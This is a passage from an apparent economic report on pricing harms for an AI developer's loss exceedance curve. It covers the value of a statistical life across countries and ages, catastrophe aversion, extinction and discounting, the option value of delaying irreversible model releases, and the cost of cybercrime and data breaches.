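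When a foreign company causes deaths, every victim should be priced at the VSL of the company's home country. The case for this is weaker if the company passes the cost of the safeguard on to users in poor countries, who might prefer a cheaper service. David Pearce objected that equal values would end with "all our national income" going to life-saving, but his objection applies to an open-ended duty to rescue people from every danger. A developer has to prevent only the harm it causes, and even at the American VSL, the deaths in the mass-casualty scenario would justify spending at most $1.42 billion a year.

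### Children and adults

The same question arises over age within a single country. In April 2024 the CPSC, which regulates household goods and toys, adopted a VSL of $26 million for children, twice the adult figure.

Supporters argued that the higher figure matched what people already do. In a statement published by the CPSC (2024), a commissioner said that Americans do more and spend more to protect children than themselves. The Consumer Federation of America (2023) had urged the agency to use at least double the adult value, arguing that a uniform figure understates the cost of a child's death and can delay action. The CPSC also based its decision on the ethical judgment that society gives priority to children's safety, according to the Harvard Center for Health Decision Science's *Consumer Agency Doubles Values for Reducing Children’s Risks*.

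Two of the commissioners immediately called the policy unprecedented, economically questionable and legally risky in *Joint Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (Feldman and Dziak, 2024). In February 2026 the CPSC withdrew the policy and returned to one value for all ages, and it explained why in the Federal Register (2026).

The evidence for doubling was thin. It came from four survey-based studies, several of them by the same researchers, and half the populations they covered were outside the United States. The surveys concerned deaths from cancer, respiratory disease and foodborne illness, not accidents with products, and some of the differences they found between children and adults could have been due to chance. Lisa Robinson of Harvard, who co-wrote the research review the agency relied on, had commented that the ratio was uncertain and found it unrealistic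 that the value of reducing a person's risk should suddenly halve on their 18th birthday.

These weaknesses cast doubt on the factor of two, but they don't show that people value the safety of children and adults equally. The OECD also advises against adjusting for age, because it finds the evidence too weak. Both bodies default to a uniform value, but neither has shown it to be correct.

Other reasons for the withdrawal had little to do with children. In 2024 the CPSC considered itself free to depart from White House guidance on the VSL because it was an independent agency. In 2026 it concluded that a 2025 presidential order bound it to that guidance. It also feared that courts would strike down rules that relied on the doubled value, and that valuing the young more highly could lead it to neglect the old. The Environmental Protection Agency had provoked an outcry in 2003 when it used a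 lower value for people over 65.

The CPSC also argued that an agency that chooses its own multiplier can make almost any regulation look worthwhile. The same concern applies to an AI developer drawing its own curve, except that the developer has an incentive to choose low values. An agency can still give children priority openly, as a policy choice, without changing the price.

Doubling the price for children would change the developer's curve much less than adjusting for income. If a quarter of the 100,000 victims were under 18, doubling the American VSL for them would add $355 billion, raising the total loss from $1.925 trillion to $2.28 trillion. On the same logarithmic chart, that would move the point about two millimetres to the right. Adjusting for income by valuing each death at a tenth of the American VSL would move it 1.4 centimetres to the left.

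## Can a value measured on small risks be multiplied by a large death toll?

The prices per death in the developer's example are mostly based on risks of a few in 100,000 a year. Multiplying them by 100,000 deaths can give the wrong total for two reasons. People may value a large risk to themselves at a different rate from a tiny one, and society may consider 100,000 deaths in one disaster worse than 100,000 separate deaths. Either problem can occur without the other. A disaster can kill 100,000 people who each had only a tiny chance of dying, while a dangerous operation exposes a patient to a large risk but can kill only that patient.

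### When the risk to each person is large

If someone has $2 million, counting future earnings, and their wellbeing is wealth^(1/7.1) if alive and zero if dead, their VSL for tiny risks is 7.1 times their wealth, or $14.2 million. *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt, 2020) uses a more general version of this model to examine whether the VSL still applies in a pandemic.

Removing a risk *p* raises the chance of survival from 1 − p to 1. The person will pay for this until the smaller fortune, held for certain, is only as good as the full fortune with the risk:

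(wealth − payment)^(1/7.1) = (1 − p) × wealth^(1/7.1)

The most they will pay is therefore wealth × [1 − (1 − p)^7.1]. By the same reasoning, the least they will accept to bear a new risk is wealth × [(1 − p)^(−7.1) − 1].

| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Willingness to pay to remove it | Willingness to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $14,200 | $14,157 | $14,258 |
| 1% | $142,000 | $137,700 | $147,900 |
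| 10% | $1.42 million | $1.05 million | $2.23 million |
| 50% | $7.1 million | $1.99 million | $272 million |
| 90% | $12.8 million | $2.00 million | $25 trillion |

Willingness to pay can't exceed $2 million because that is all the person has. To remove a 50% risk, they would give up all but about $15,000. Willingness to accept has no such limit. To accept a 50% risk, they would have to be twice as well off if they survived. Each extra dollar adds less to wellbeing than the one before, so this would take 137 times their present wealth. No sum would persuade them to accept certain death, because the model assumes money has no value to them after they die.

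The amounts people say they would pay and accept also diverge, even for injuries from which they would recover. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, describe the 1997 survey of 167 people behind the current British price. It asked about a road injury with two weeks in hospital and full recovery after 18 months. On average, respondents would pay £5,258 to avoid the injury but wanted £33,746 to suffer it. Sixteen refused to accept any extra risk of death in exchange for a cure. Taken literally, their answers make death infinitely worse than the injury, so the researchers had to leave those answers out of the average.

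Poorer people reach the limit on payment sooner. Hammitt considers a household with $60,000, a VSL of $10 million and a 1% risk of death this year. In the model, it would pay $9,210 to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, close to the $10,000 that the VSL implies. To eliminate the risk, it would pay $48,600, less than half of the implied $100,000. Even that seems implausible to Hammitt, since comparable households spend about $35,000 a year on housing, transport and food alone. People may set aside a fixed share of their income for safety and refuse to go beyond it. But people with a fatal disease might give up nearly everything for a cure, so the model could be right.

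The VSL is therefore a good guide up to a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per person. Below that level, the choice between willingness to pay and willingness to accept also makes little difference, even though willingness to accept suits a risk that a company imposes on strangers.

### Why a large death toll can still mean a small risk

Suppose all 100,000 victims of the developer's mass-casualty scenario live in a city of 200,000. The event has a 0.1% chance of happening this year and would kill half the residents, so each resident's risk of dying in it is 0.05%. In the model, each would pay $7,089 to remove that risk, or $1.418 billion in total. Multiplying 100,000 deaths by $14.2 million and by 0.1% gives almost exactly the same amount, $1.42 billion.

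Once the event was under way, each resident would face a 50% risk of death and could pay at most $1.99 million to avoid it. That comes to $397 billion for the city, compared with $1.42 trillion on the curve. The $1.42 trillion is still the right figure for deciding on precautions, because people have to choose them before anyone knows whether the event will happen. Multiplying it by the event's probability gives the value of prevention to the people at risk. The same holds for a 0.001% yearly chance of extinction, counting only the deaths of people now alive.

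Multiplying by the VSL fails when each person's yearly risk is large. If a million people each faced a 50% risk of death this year, multiplying the 500,000 expected deaths by the VSL would give $7.1 trillion, which is more than the $2 trillion those people own in total. They would want $272 trillion to accept the risk. A company that endangered one small town might conceivably pay that much per person, but if a whole country were at risk, hardly anyone would be outside the risk to pay the compensation.

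For dangers on this scale, economists can estimate the share of its consumption a society would give up to avoid them. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, convert mass deaths into an equally bad fall in consumption, and find that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. Hammitt cites an estimate that the average American would give up over a third of a year's consumption to remove a COVID-19 risk of 8 in 1,000. These shares still depend on a VSL, but they can't exceed the society's total consumption.

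### Weighting deaths that happen together

Catastrophe aversion means treating many deaths in one event as worse than the same number spread over many events. A common way to include it is to count *N* deaths in one event as N^a deaths. An exponent *a* of 1 counts every death the same, and an exponent above 1 makes each death count for more as the toll rises. The table applies four exponents to the developer's example, at $14.2 million per counted death.

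| Exponent | 30 deaths count as | 100,000 deaths count as | Price of the 100,000 deaths | Total loss in the mass-casualty scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 17 | 15,800 | $225 billion | $730 billion |
| 1 | 30 | 100,000 | $1.42 trillion | $1.925 trillion |
| 1.1 | 42 | 316,000 | $4.49 trillion | $5.0 trillion |
| 1.2 | 59 | 1,000,000 | $14.2 trillion | $14.7 trillion |

An exponent of 1.2 roughly doubles the price of the hospital deaths and multiplies the price of the mass-casualty deaths by ten. This moves the mass-casualty point 2.7 centimetres to the right on the same logarithmic chart, compared with 1.1 centimetres for switching from the British price per death to the American one.

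The best argument for such a weight is that a disaster destroys more than individual lives. If 5,000 people die in one town, the survivors may lose most of their relatives and neighbours, along with their employers and schools, whereas nearly every community keeps functioning if the same number die across a country. Institutions can also fail when people need them. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, point out that courts would probably not be operating after a large asteroid strike, so victims could not rely on them for compensation. Public alarm adds to the losses if people avoid a technology or a region for years afterwards.

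The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose example Rheinberger and Treich discuss, compares three problems. One has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has an even chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. All three have 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would tackle the first problem first, because he thinks that losing two-thirds of the American population is far worse than a million separate losses of 200 people. Raising each death toll to the power of 1.2 before multiplying by its probability also puts that problem first, with scores of about 9,100, 660 and 580.

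### Fairness, lives saved and warning signs

Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that catastrophe aversion conflicts with sharing risks fairly. Suppose two workers must do a dangerous task. If one does all of it, that worker has a 10% chance of dying and the other has none. If they split it, each has an independent 5% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 either way, but splitting the task creates a 0.25% chance that both die. Any exponent above 1 on the number of deaths therefore favours leaving one worker with all the danger. Keeney assumed that people's risks are independent. Rheinberger and Treich note that the result extends to some linked risks but not to all, so the conflict is less certain for a pathogen that would strike everyone together.

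An exponent above 1 can also lead to more deaths. At 1.2, one disaster with 1,000 deaths counts as much as 3,981 separate deaths. A regulator who could prevent either the disaster or 3,000 separate deaths would prevent the disaster, and 2,000 more people would die. That choice might be defensible if the disaster also wrecked a city, but then the damage to the city would be what justified it, and the analyst could count that damage directly.

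The result also depends on what the analyst treats as one event. If misuse of an AI system kills 1,000 people in each of 100 cities, the 100,000 deaths count as a million if they are treated as one event and as about 398,000 if they are treated as a hundred events. The grouping makes no difference with an exponent of 1.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued against using any function of the death toll to model an accident's effect on society. One of their reasons was that accidents are signals of what may come. The public learns little about buses from a crash that kills thirty people. An AI-assisted poisoning that killed three might show that thousands of people could now do the same, and the reaction could be much larger. If deaths are raised to the power of 1.2, the bus crash scores 59 and the poisoning less than 4. The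 crash scores higher with any exponent above zero, so changing the exponent can't correct this.

### What the public prefers

British Rail adopted a premium for large accidents before anyone had established whether passengers wanted one. In 1994 it valued a death at £715,330 where passengers had considerable control, as in platform accidents, and at £2 million where many people were exposed and had little control. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, the higher figure was based on expert judgement about six factors, including the potential for catastrophe.

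London Underground asked people how they compare deaths in large accidents with deaths in small ones. A fire at King's Cross station had killed 31 people in 1987, and the operator expected about half of its passenger deaths over time to occur in accidents that killed ten or more. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) reports the results from 30 focus groups, with 222 participants who used both the Underground and cars. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% disagreed. When offered two safety schemes that would each prevent 25 to 30 deaths, 46% preferred the one aimed at small accidents, 23% preferred the one aimed at large accidents, and the rest had no preference.

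The researchers then asked everyone who preferred one scheme how many small accidents would have to be prevented for the two schemes to be equally good. On average, respondents valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. The researchers later decided that this average gave too much weight to people with extreme ratios, and a better method lowered the figure to 0.79.

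These answers are good evidence against a premium for accidents of that size, but weaker evidence of how bad people think large accidents are, because some participants doubted that spending could prevent accidents that each have their own unpredictable cause. The study found a premium for Underground deaths over road deaths, which Jones-Lee and Loomes attributed to control, voluntariness and responsibility. Most of that premium also disappeared under the later method, and British road and rail appraisals have used the same price per death since 2003.

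Most other studies found similar results. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show people accepting the more catastrophic option, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. One experiment on road accidents gave an estimated exponent of 0.84, the lowest in the table above. In another experiment, with tolls from 100 to 100,000 deaths, at least 70% of participants always preferred gambling on a larger toll to accepting a certain smaller one.

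Some studies, however, have found catastrophe aversion. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) found that 100 of 118 people would rather sacrifice one unidentified member of a group of 100 than expose each member to an independent 1% risk of death. A later replication found the reverse, with 42 of 53 preferring the shared risk. Catastrophe aversion also appeared among 22 senior French officials and in a survey about nuclear accidents. It may be stronger among people who would have to answer for a disaster, or for hazards that people dread, which could well include AI.

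People's choices also depend on how the options are worded. In an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people, participants chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Only 22% chose the certain outcome when the researchers described it as 400 people dying, but 72% chose it when they described it as saving 200. In a later study that included both descriptions in the same question, 43% chose it.

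Some of the apparent acceptance of catastrophes is a preference for fairness. In one experiment, 52 of 53 people would give 100 islanders equal doses of a scarce serum rather than give half of them double doses. The review counts this as accepting catastrophe because equal doses make the death toll more variable. But both options have ten expected deaths, and the standard deviation is 3.00 for equal doses and 2.96 for unequal ones, a difference too small to plausibly explain the participants' choice.

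Most of the studies involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, and all the choices about lives are hypothetical. Rheinberger and Treich also suggest that people can't emotionally grasp very large tolls. If so, their answers may be a poor guide to how much 100,000 deaths matter. That is a reason to distrust the surveys, but it doesn't show that the exponent should be 1.2.

### Choosing a rule for the curve

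The better default is to keep the exponent at 1 and add indirect losses, such as failed institutions and the costs of public alarm, as separate items. Readers can then see which losses are counted beyond the deaths and dispute each estimate. An exponent above 1 combines those estimates into a single number, so readers can't examine them separately. The exponent also sets the slope of the limit lines that some regulators draw on F-N curves.

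Someone who still prefers an exponent above 1 should state it, define what counts as one event, and show the curve for an exponent of 1 alongside their own. They should also leave out any separate allowance for losses the exponent is meant to cover. In the mass-casualty scenario, an exponent of 1.2 adds $12.8 trillion, more than 25 times the $500 billion the estimate already includes for economic harm to others. They should be able to explain roughly what that $12.8 trillion consists of.

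## How can extinction and other irreversible losses be given a figure?

The developer's curve still shows extinction at a placeholder of $20 billion. Pricing 8 billion deaths at the American figure of $14.2 million each gives about $114,000 trillion, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. On the same logarithmic chart, this moves the extinction point 20 centimetres to the right, which puts it 14 centimetres beyond the mass-casualty event.

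The average loss changes even more. At a probability of 0.001% a year, extinction adds about $1.1 trillion to society's average annual loss, while the other three scenarios together add about $2 billion. So 99.8% of the average depends on the least certain probability in the list.

### What a sum larger than the world's wealth means

Nobody could pay or receive $114,000 trillion. Like any total based on the VSL, the figure makes sense only as a rate for trading money against small probabilities. If 8 billion people each paid $142 to remove a 0.001% yearly risk, the total would be $1.1 trillion, or about 1% of world output.

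The OECD's worldwide price of $2.7 million per death suits people who pay for their own protection. At that price, the payment falls to $27 per person and the total to $216 billion. When a developer imposes the risk, the $1.1 trillion is roughly what the system would have to be worth each year to the people it endangers.

Martin and Pindyck did the same multiplication for the United States alone. They got about $3,000 trillion for the lives of all Americans, nearly four times their figure for the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. In their model, a typical VSL is seven times a person's lifetime wealth. But if ε, which sets how quickly extra money loses value, is 2, dying is only as bad as losing seven-eighths of that wealth. The two results are consistent because the VSL applies only to small risks. Martin and Pindyck also cite an estimate, based on American health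 spending, that the VSL is $8.4 million and the most a person would pay to escape certain death is $447,000.

An analyst could therefore plot extinction at an eighth of the original figure, about $14,000 trillion. But the average loss calculated from the curve would then value removing a 0.001% risk at $18 per person instead of $142, so no single position on the axis can show both how much people have to lose and how much prevention is worth to them.

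### Jones's estimate for AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the annual GDP per person of $85,000. If the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years, that benefit could justify spending 5% to 10% of income a year to avoid it, before accounting for how well the spending works. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

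Jones's model has one typical person with income *y*, who spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a period of several years, with probability δ(x). The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V

where *u* is the wellbeing from consumption now, *V* is the wellbeing from the rest of the person's life and β discounts it for the delay. At the best *x*, one more dollar spent on safety adds exactly as much expected wellbeing as one more dollar consumed. Rearranged, this condition becomes

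safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years for the value of life give 1.8%. In slides from July 2025, Jones reached the same 1.8% with a tenth of the risk and ten times the effectiveness.

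The full model lets effectiveness fall as spending rises. Jones ran it 10 million times, drawing each assumption at random from a range:

| Assumption | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by spending one whole year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
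| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Value placed on future generations | none | none |

With the central values, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is halved, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. The average across all runs is 8.1%. In about 65% of runs, the best choice is to spend at least 1% of GDP, and in 33% it is to spend nothing.

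The average of 8.1% depends on ranges that Jones chose, and little evidence supports the range for effectiveness. Jones ends the slides by asking what evidence there is on how well such spending works. Some runs have no spending, because spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. With the central values, it prevents about $3, but with an initial risk of 0.1% it prevents only about 30 cents.

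The hypothetical developer's extinction risk of 0.001% a year comes to about 0.01% over ten years, so in Jones's model the first dollar spent on reducing it would prevent about 3 cents of harm. Extinction can therefore add $1.1 trillion a year to the average loss without justifying any spending of the kind Jones models. The average loss measures what removing the danger would be worth, which is no help if nobody knows how to remove it at that price. A developer can also decide not to release the system, an option Jones's model leaves out because it takes AI development as given.

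Jones had earlier asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. The answer was 33% if extra consumption loses its value slowly, and 2% or less if it does so faster. In one of the faster cases, the acceptable risk rose to 25% if AI also halved death rates from other causes. Jones treated dying from AI and dying from cancer as equally bad for each person, and so gave the survival of humanity no value beyond the survival of the people now alive.

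### Other calculations with the same method

The American judge Richard Posner made a similar case in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Jones notes that Posner used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid existential risks. Shulman and Thornley apply the method to the American government's budget in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From published estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate a 17% chance of such a catastrophe over the next century, which gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years.

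They then propose a set of precautions, including better vaccines and AI safety research, that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. If these lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, they would save 181,500 American lives on average. At a deliberately low VSL of $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. People already alive would receive about 80% of the benefit.

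The weak point is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley judge plausible but did not measure. With their cautious VSL and discount rate, the precautions would fail the test if they lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 points. With the values they consider more realistic (a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate), a reduction of 0.025 points would be enough.

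The online essay *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses forecasts from a 2022 tournament in which more than 200 people spent four months estimating such risks. Their combined forecast for extinction by 2050 was 0.3%. Lowering that risk by a hundredth, to 0.297%, would be worth about $35 billion to the United States at a VSL of $7 million and a 3% discount rate. If every life in the world were valued at the same amount, the reduction would be worth $891 billion.

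For extinction caused by AI alone, the result depends heavily on whose forecast the analyst uses. The tournament's superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, put the risk by 2050 at 0.03%, while its AI experts put it at 1.1%. Using the experts' forecast would make the same proportional reduction in risk about 37 times as valuable. The American and British prices per death differ by a factor of only 4.5, so research on the probability of extinction would narrow the range more than research on the VSL.

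The amounts people would give up to prevent different catastrophes cannot simply be added together. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with two certain future disasters, each of which would halve consumption. People would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent either one, but only 60% to prevent both, because each sacrifice makes the next more painful. If prevention costs 35% of consumption per disaster, each project passes a cost-benefit test when judged separately, yet the best choice is to prevent only one. This would matter to a government that spent several percent of GDP on AI and several more on pandemics, but a developer's precautions are far too small for it to matter.

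### When the average loss has no limit

Suppose the yearly chance of losing at least $1 billion is 1%, the chance of losing at least $10 billion is 0.1%, and the pattern continues forever. On logarithmic axes, the loss curve is a straight line. Each tenfold range of losses adds about $23 million to the yearly average, and since there is no last range, the average is infinite. Economists call a distribution fat-tailed when the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially, as it does here.

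Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved the "dismal theorem", which concerns how much consumption people would give up today to guarantee themselves one extra unit in the future. They should give up more if they might be very poor then, because the extra unit would matter more to them. If ε is 2, a unit is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth.

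Analysts have only limited data for estimating how widely future outcomes might vary. Weitzman showed that uncertainty about this spread turns even a thin-tailed bell curve into a fat-tailed one. Suppose the probability falls with the fourth power of the drop in consumption, measured on a logarithmic scale. Compared with a fall to a tenth of today's consumption, a fall to a hundredth is then 16 times less likely but makes each extra unit 100 times more valuable, and a fall to a thousandth is 81 times less likely but makes each extra unit 10,000 times more valuable. With more data the probability falls faster, but the value eventually rises faster still, so the amount people should give up is infinite.

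Weitzman avoided the infinity by setting a floor under consumption, based on a figure like the VSL for civilisation as a whole. If that figure is 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is 1% of today's level, and at 1,000 times it is 0.1%. Nobody knows the right figure, and as it rises the result grows without limit. Any other cutoff for the worst outcomes has the same drawback, because the result depends on where the analyst sets it.

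In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010) describes these conditions as concerning both people's aversion to risk and the structure of the uncertainty. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

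An infinite average would also be useless for making decisions, because a 0.001% risk and a 0.0001% risk of an infinite loss would have the same average even though the smaller risk is better. The VSL gives a finite figure for the deaths of everyone alive today, so the theorem does not show that those deaths are an infinite loss. But Weitzman's warning about cut-offs applies to any loss curve. If the developer had left out extinction as too speculative, its average loss would have been $2 billion a year, and the chart would not have shown how much the omission had lowered that figure.

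### Discounting and people not yet born

The $114,000 trillion figure covers only people alive now. Suppose that without extinction the population would stay at 8 billion, with 100 million births a year, and the analyst values each new life at $14.2 million. Each year's births are then worth $1,420 trillion. Dividing this by the net discount rate (the discount rate minus the growth rate of the VSL) gives the present value of all future births.

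| Net discount rate | Value of future people (trillions of dollars) | Total for extinction (trillions of dollars) | Average yearly loss at a 0.001% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20,000 | 134,000 | $1.3 trillion |
| 3% | 47,000 | 161,000 | $1.6 trillion |
| 1% | 142,000 | 256,000 | $2.6 trillion |
| 0.1% | 1.4 million | 1.5 million | $15 trillion |
| 0%, for a million years | 1.4 billion | 1.4 billion | $14,200 trillion |

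At ordinary discount rates, counting future people raises the figure by less than half. The US government has used rates of 2% to 7%. But if the VSL grows by 2% a year, a discount rate of 3% becomes a net rate of 1%, and counting future people more than doubles the figure. At 0% over a million years, counting them multiplies the figure by about 12,500. Removing a one-in-12-million chance of extinction would then be worth a year of world output.

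Shulman and Thornley object to basing policy on such figures. They argue that a government that put overwhelming weight on future generations would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and would lose their support. Losing public support is a good reason for a democratic government not to spend on this basis, but it does not show that future people are worth little.

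Discounting has the opposite problem. At 3% a year, 8 billion deaths in 500 years count the same as about 3,050 deaths today. The tournament calculation shows the effect over a shorter period. The forecast risk of extinction by 2100 is more than three times the risk by 2050, yet lowering the 2100 risk by a hundredth is worth $27.5 billion to the United States, compared with $34.5 billion for the 2050 risk. The 2100 figure is lower because the essay assumes that the benefit arrives at the end of each period.

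A low discount rate need not produce an enormous figure if humanity faces other dangers, because preventing one catastrophe is worth less when another is likely to follow. If some other cause had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity every year, the future would last about 1,000 years on average, and the value of future people would be the same as in the 0.1% row even without discounting.

The VSL measures what living people will pay for their own safety, so it cannot settle how much future people should count. Living people may still care whether humanity continues, and Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend as much on this as citizens are willing to pay. Jones tested a modest way to count future people, treating all future generations together as one population the size of today's, with each life worth twice as much because it is lived from birth. This triples the value at stake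 and raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The main figure should cover only people alive now, with future people on a separate line that states the population, the number of years and the discount rate.

### Irreversible losses short of extinction

A loss can be permanent even if nearly everyone survives. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that standard appraisals can favour irreversible steps too strongly when waiting would bring new information. Quasi-option value is the value of what one may learn by delaying such a step.

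Suppose releasing a system brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous and causes a permanent loss of 150. Releasing it now is worth 20 − 15, or 5 on average. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit, so if the developer learned nothing in the meantime, a later release would be worth 10 − 15, or −5, which is worse than never releasing the system. An appraiser who ignores learning would therefore compare 5 with 0 and recommend immediate release.

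Now suppose one period of testing reveals for certain whether the system is dangerous. The developer releases it only if it is safe, which gives a 90% chance of earning 10, or 9 on average. The quasi-option value is 9, the difference in expected value between waiting with the test and waiting without it. Waiting is now worth 4 more than immediate release.

The advantage of waiting depends on how good the test is. If the test never raises a false alarm but misses some dangerous systems, waiting is better than immediate release only if the test catches more than about 71% of them. If the danger would appear only after release, the developer learns nothing by waiting, so waiting has no quasi-option value.

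Waiting may also be unnecessary if the harm can be stopped. Suppose the same loss of 150 arrived as 75 in each period, and the developer could prevent the second 75 by withdrawing the system. Immediate release would then be worth 11.5 on average, more than the 9 from waiting. The best decision therefore depends on whether the harm can be stopped, even when the possible loss is the same. Jones cites a 2024 result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that when a new technology has large benefits and large costs, it can be best to delay adoption if the costs are irreversible.

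### Marking what cannot be undone

A loss exceedance curve shows how large a loss may be but not whether anyone can undo it. The loss of 150 appears at the same point whether it is permanent or the developer can halve it by withdrawing the system. Moving the permanent loss further to the right would not solve this, because the loss is no larger. Quasi-option value depends on what the developer could learn by waiting, so the quasi-option value of 9 belongs in the comparison between releasing now and releasing later.

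The simplest remedy is to mark irreversible losses with a symbol. The developer could draw its curve as far as the mass-casualty event at $1.925 trillion, break the axis, and place a labelled symbol for extinction beyond the break at a height of 0.001%. The same symbol could mark permanent losses of ordinary size at their usual place on the curve. Readers would then see which losses are irreversible, but would still have to judge how much that matters.

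The developer could also report the probability of extinction separately, next to the curve. A regulator could then set a limit on that probability without agreeing on a price for extinction or on the value of future people. But a limit alone would not show whether to spend more on reducing the risk once it is below the limit. A price is still useful for comparing safeguards. At the American price, halving a 0.001% yearly risk is worth about $570 billion a year to the people now alive.

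Analysts can also cap the axis, so that its last mark means "$10 trillion or more". This keeps the chart readable and leaves every probability below the cap unchanged, but an average loss calculated from the chart would be far too low. Extinction would add only $100 million a year to that average instead of $1.1 trillion, and would count for about a twentieth as much as the mass-casualty event. Anyone who caps the axis should therefore calculate the average from the uncapped losses, and report it both with and without extinction.

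The developer's best choice is to mark extinction as a point on the curve and state its probability separately. This keeps the rest of the curve readable and lets people who reject every price in the calculation still see the probability of extinction.

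## How are harms to society other than death and property damage priced?

If misuse of the developer's system shut down hospitals' computers, the loss would include more than the thirty deaths and $2 billion of economic harm. Criminals might publish patients' records, staff might suffer lasting anxiety, and people who no longer trusted the hospitals might put off treatment. Other kinds of misuse could put people out of work, sway an election or poison a river. The VSL doesn't cover these losses, and few of them have a market price. Analysts price them by adding up the bills they cause, by asking people what they would pay to avoid them, or by measuring how much they lower people's life satisfaction.

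### Adding up the costs of cybercrime

Adding up costs is the least controversial method, because each item is money that somebody lost or spent. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses this method to estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion of this directly. Businesses and public bodies lose another $200 billion to theft, ransoms and repairs, and defensive spending adds $100 billion.

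The business figure shows how much judgement goes into such a total. In a British government survey, 43% of businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year. About 16% of those were harmed, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average, or $726 when spread over every business in the survey. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this to allow for other incidents, multiply it by 1.4 million businesses, and scale it up by 1.8 to include the public sector and by 32 to cover the world. This gives about $180 billion, which they round to $200 billion. The tripling is a guess. Counting only the worst incident would give $60 billion, and treating all of the roughly 20 attacks a year on each affected business as being as costly as the worst would give $1.2 trillion.

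The total leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, harm to national security and lost trust in online services. It also leaves out deaths and lost access to public services, so a hospital shutdown would add little beyond the ransom and the repairs. Cybersecurity Ventures, a research firm, predicted a broader total of $10.5 trillion in damage for 2025, including harm to intellectual property and reputations, according to Cybercrime Magazine's *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026). But the $10 trillion gap between the two totals doesn't measure the missing harms, because the methods differ too much. Lukosiute and colleagues also warn that security vendors gain publicity from large numbers.

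Much of the $500 billion is also money that criminals gain. Treating that money as a mere transfer would leave most of what individuals lose off the societal curve. It is more sensible to count the victims' losses, give the criminals' gains no weight, and state this choice on the chart.

A developer needs to estimate only the damage that its own system adds. On the central estimate, a 20% rise in cybercrime caused by AI would add $100 billion a year in losses, and a 0.2% rise would add $1 billion. The data are too poor to detect such increases directly. They would also differ from the scenarios on the developer's curve, because the harm comes every year in many small incidents. If the developer's system raised world cybercrime by 0.02%, it would add $100 million to every year's loss. The probability of losing $100 million or more on the societal curve would then rise from 21.7% to nearly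 100%. Anterola and colleagues point out that the damage test in California's SB 53 applies to a single incident, so it would not count this harm.

### What a data breach costs its victims

*Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu, 2026) adds up the costs of identity theft in the United States using six national surveys from between 2008 and 2021. It counts stolen money that victims never recovered, legal fees, time spent sorting out the problem (valued at the average wage) and medical care for distress. In 2021 these costs came to $295.73 per victim, or about $7.1 billion for 23.9 million victims.

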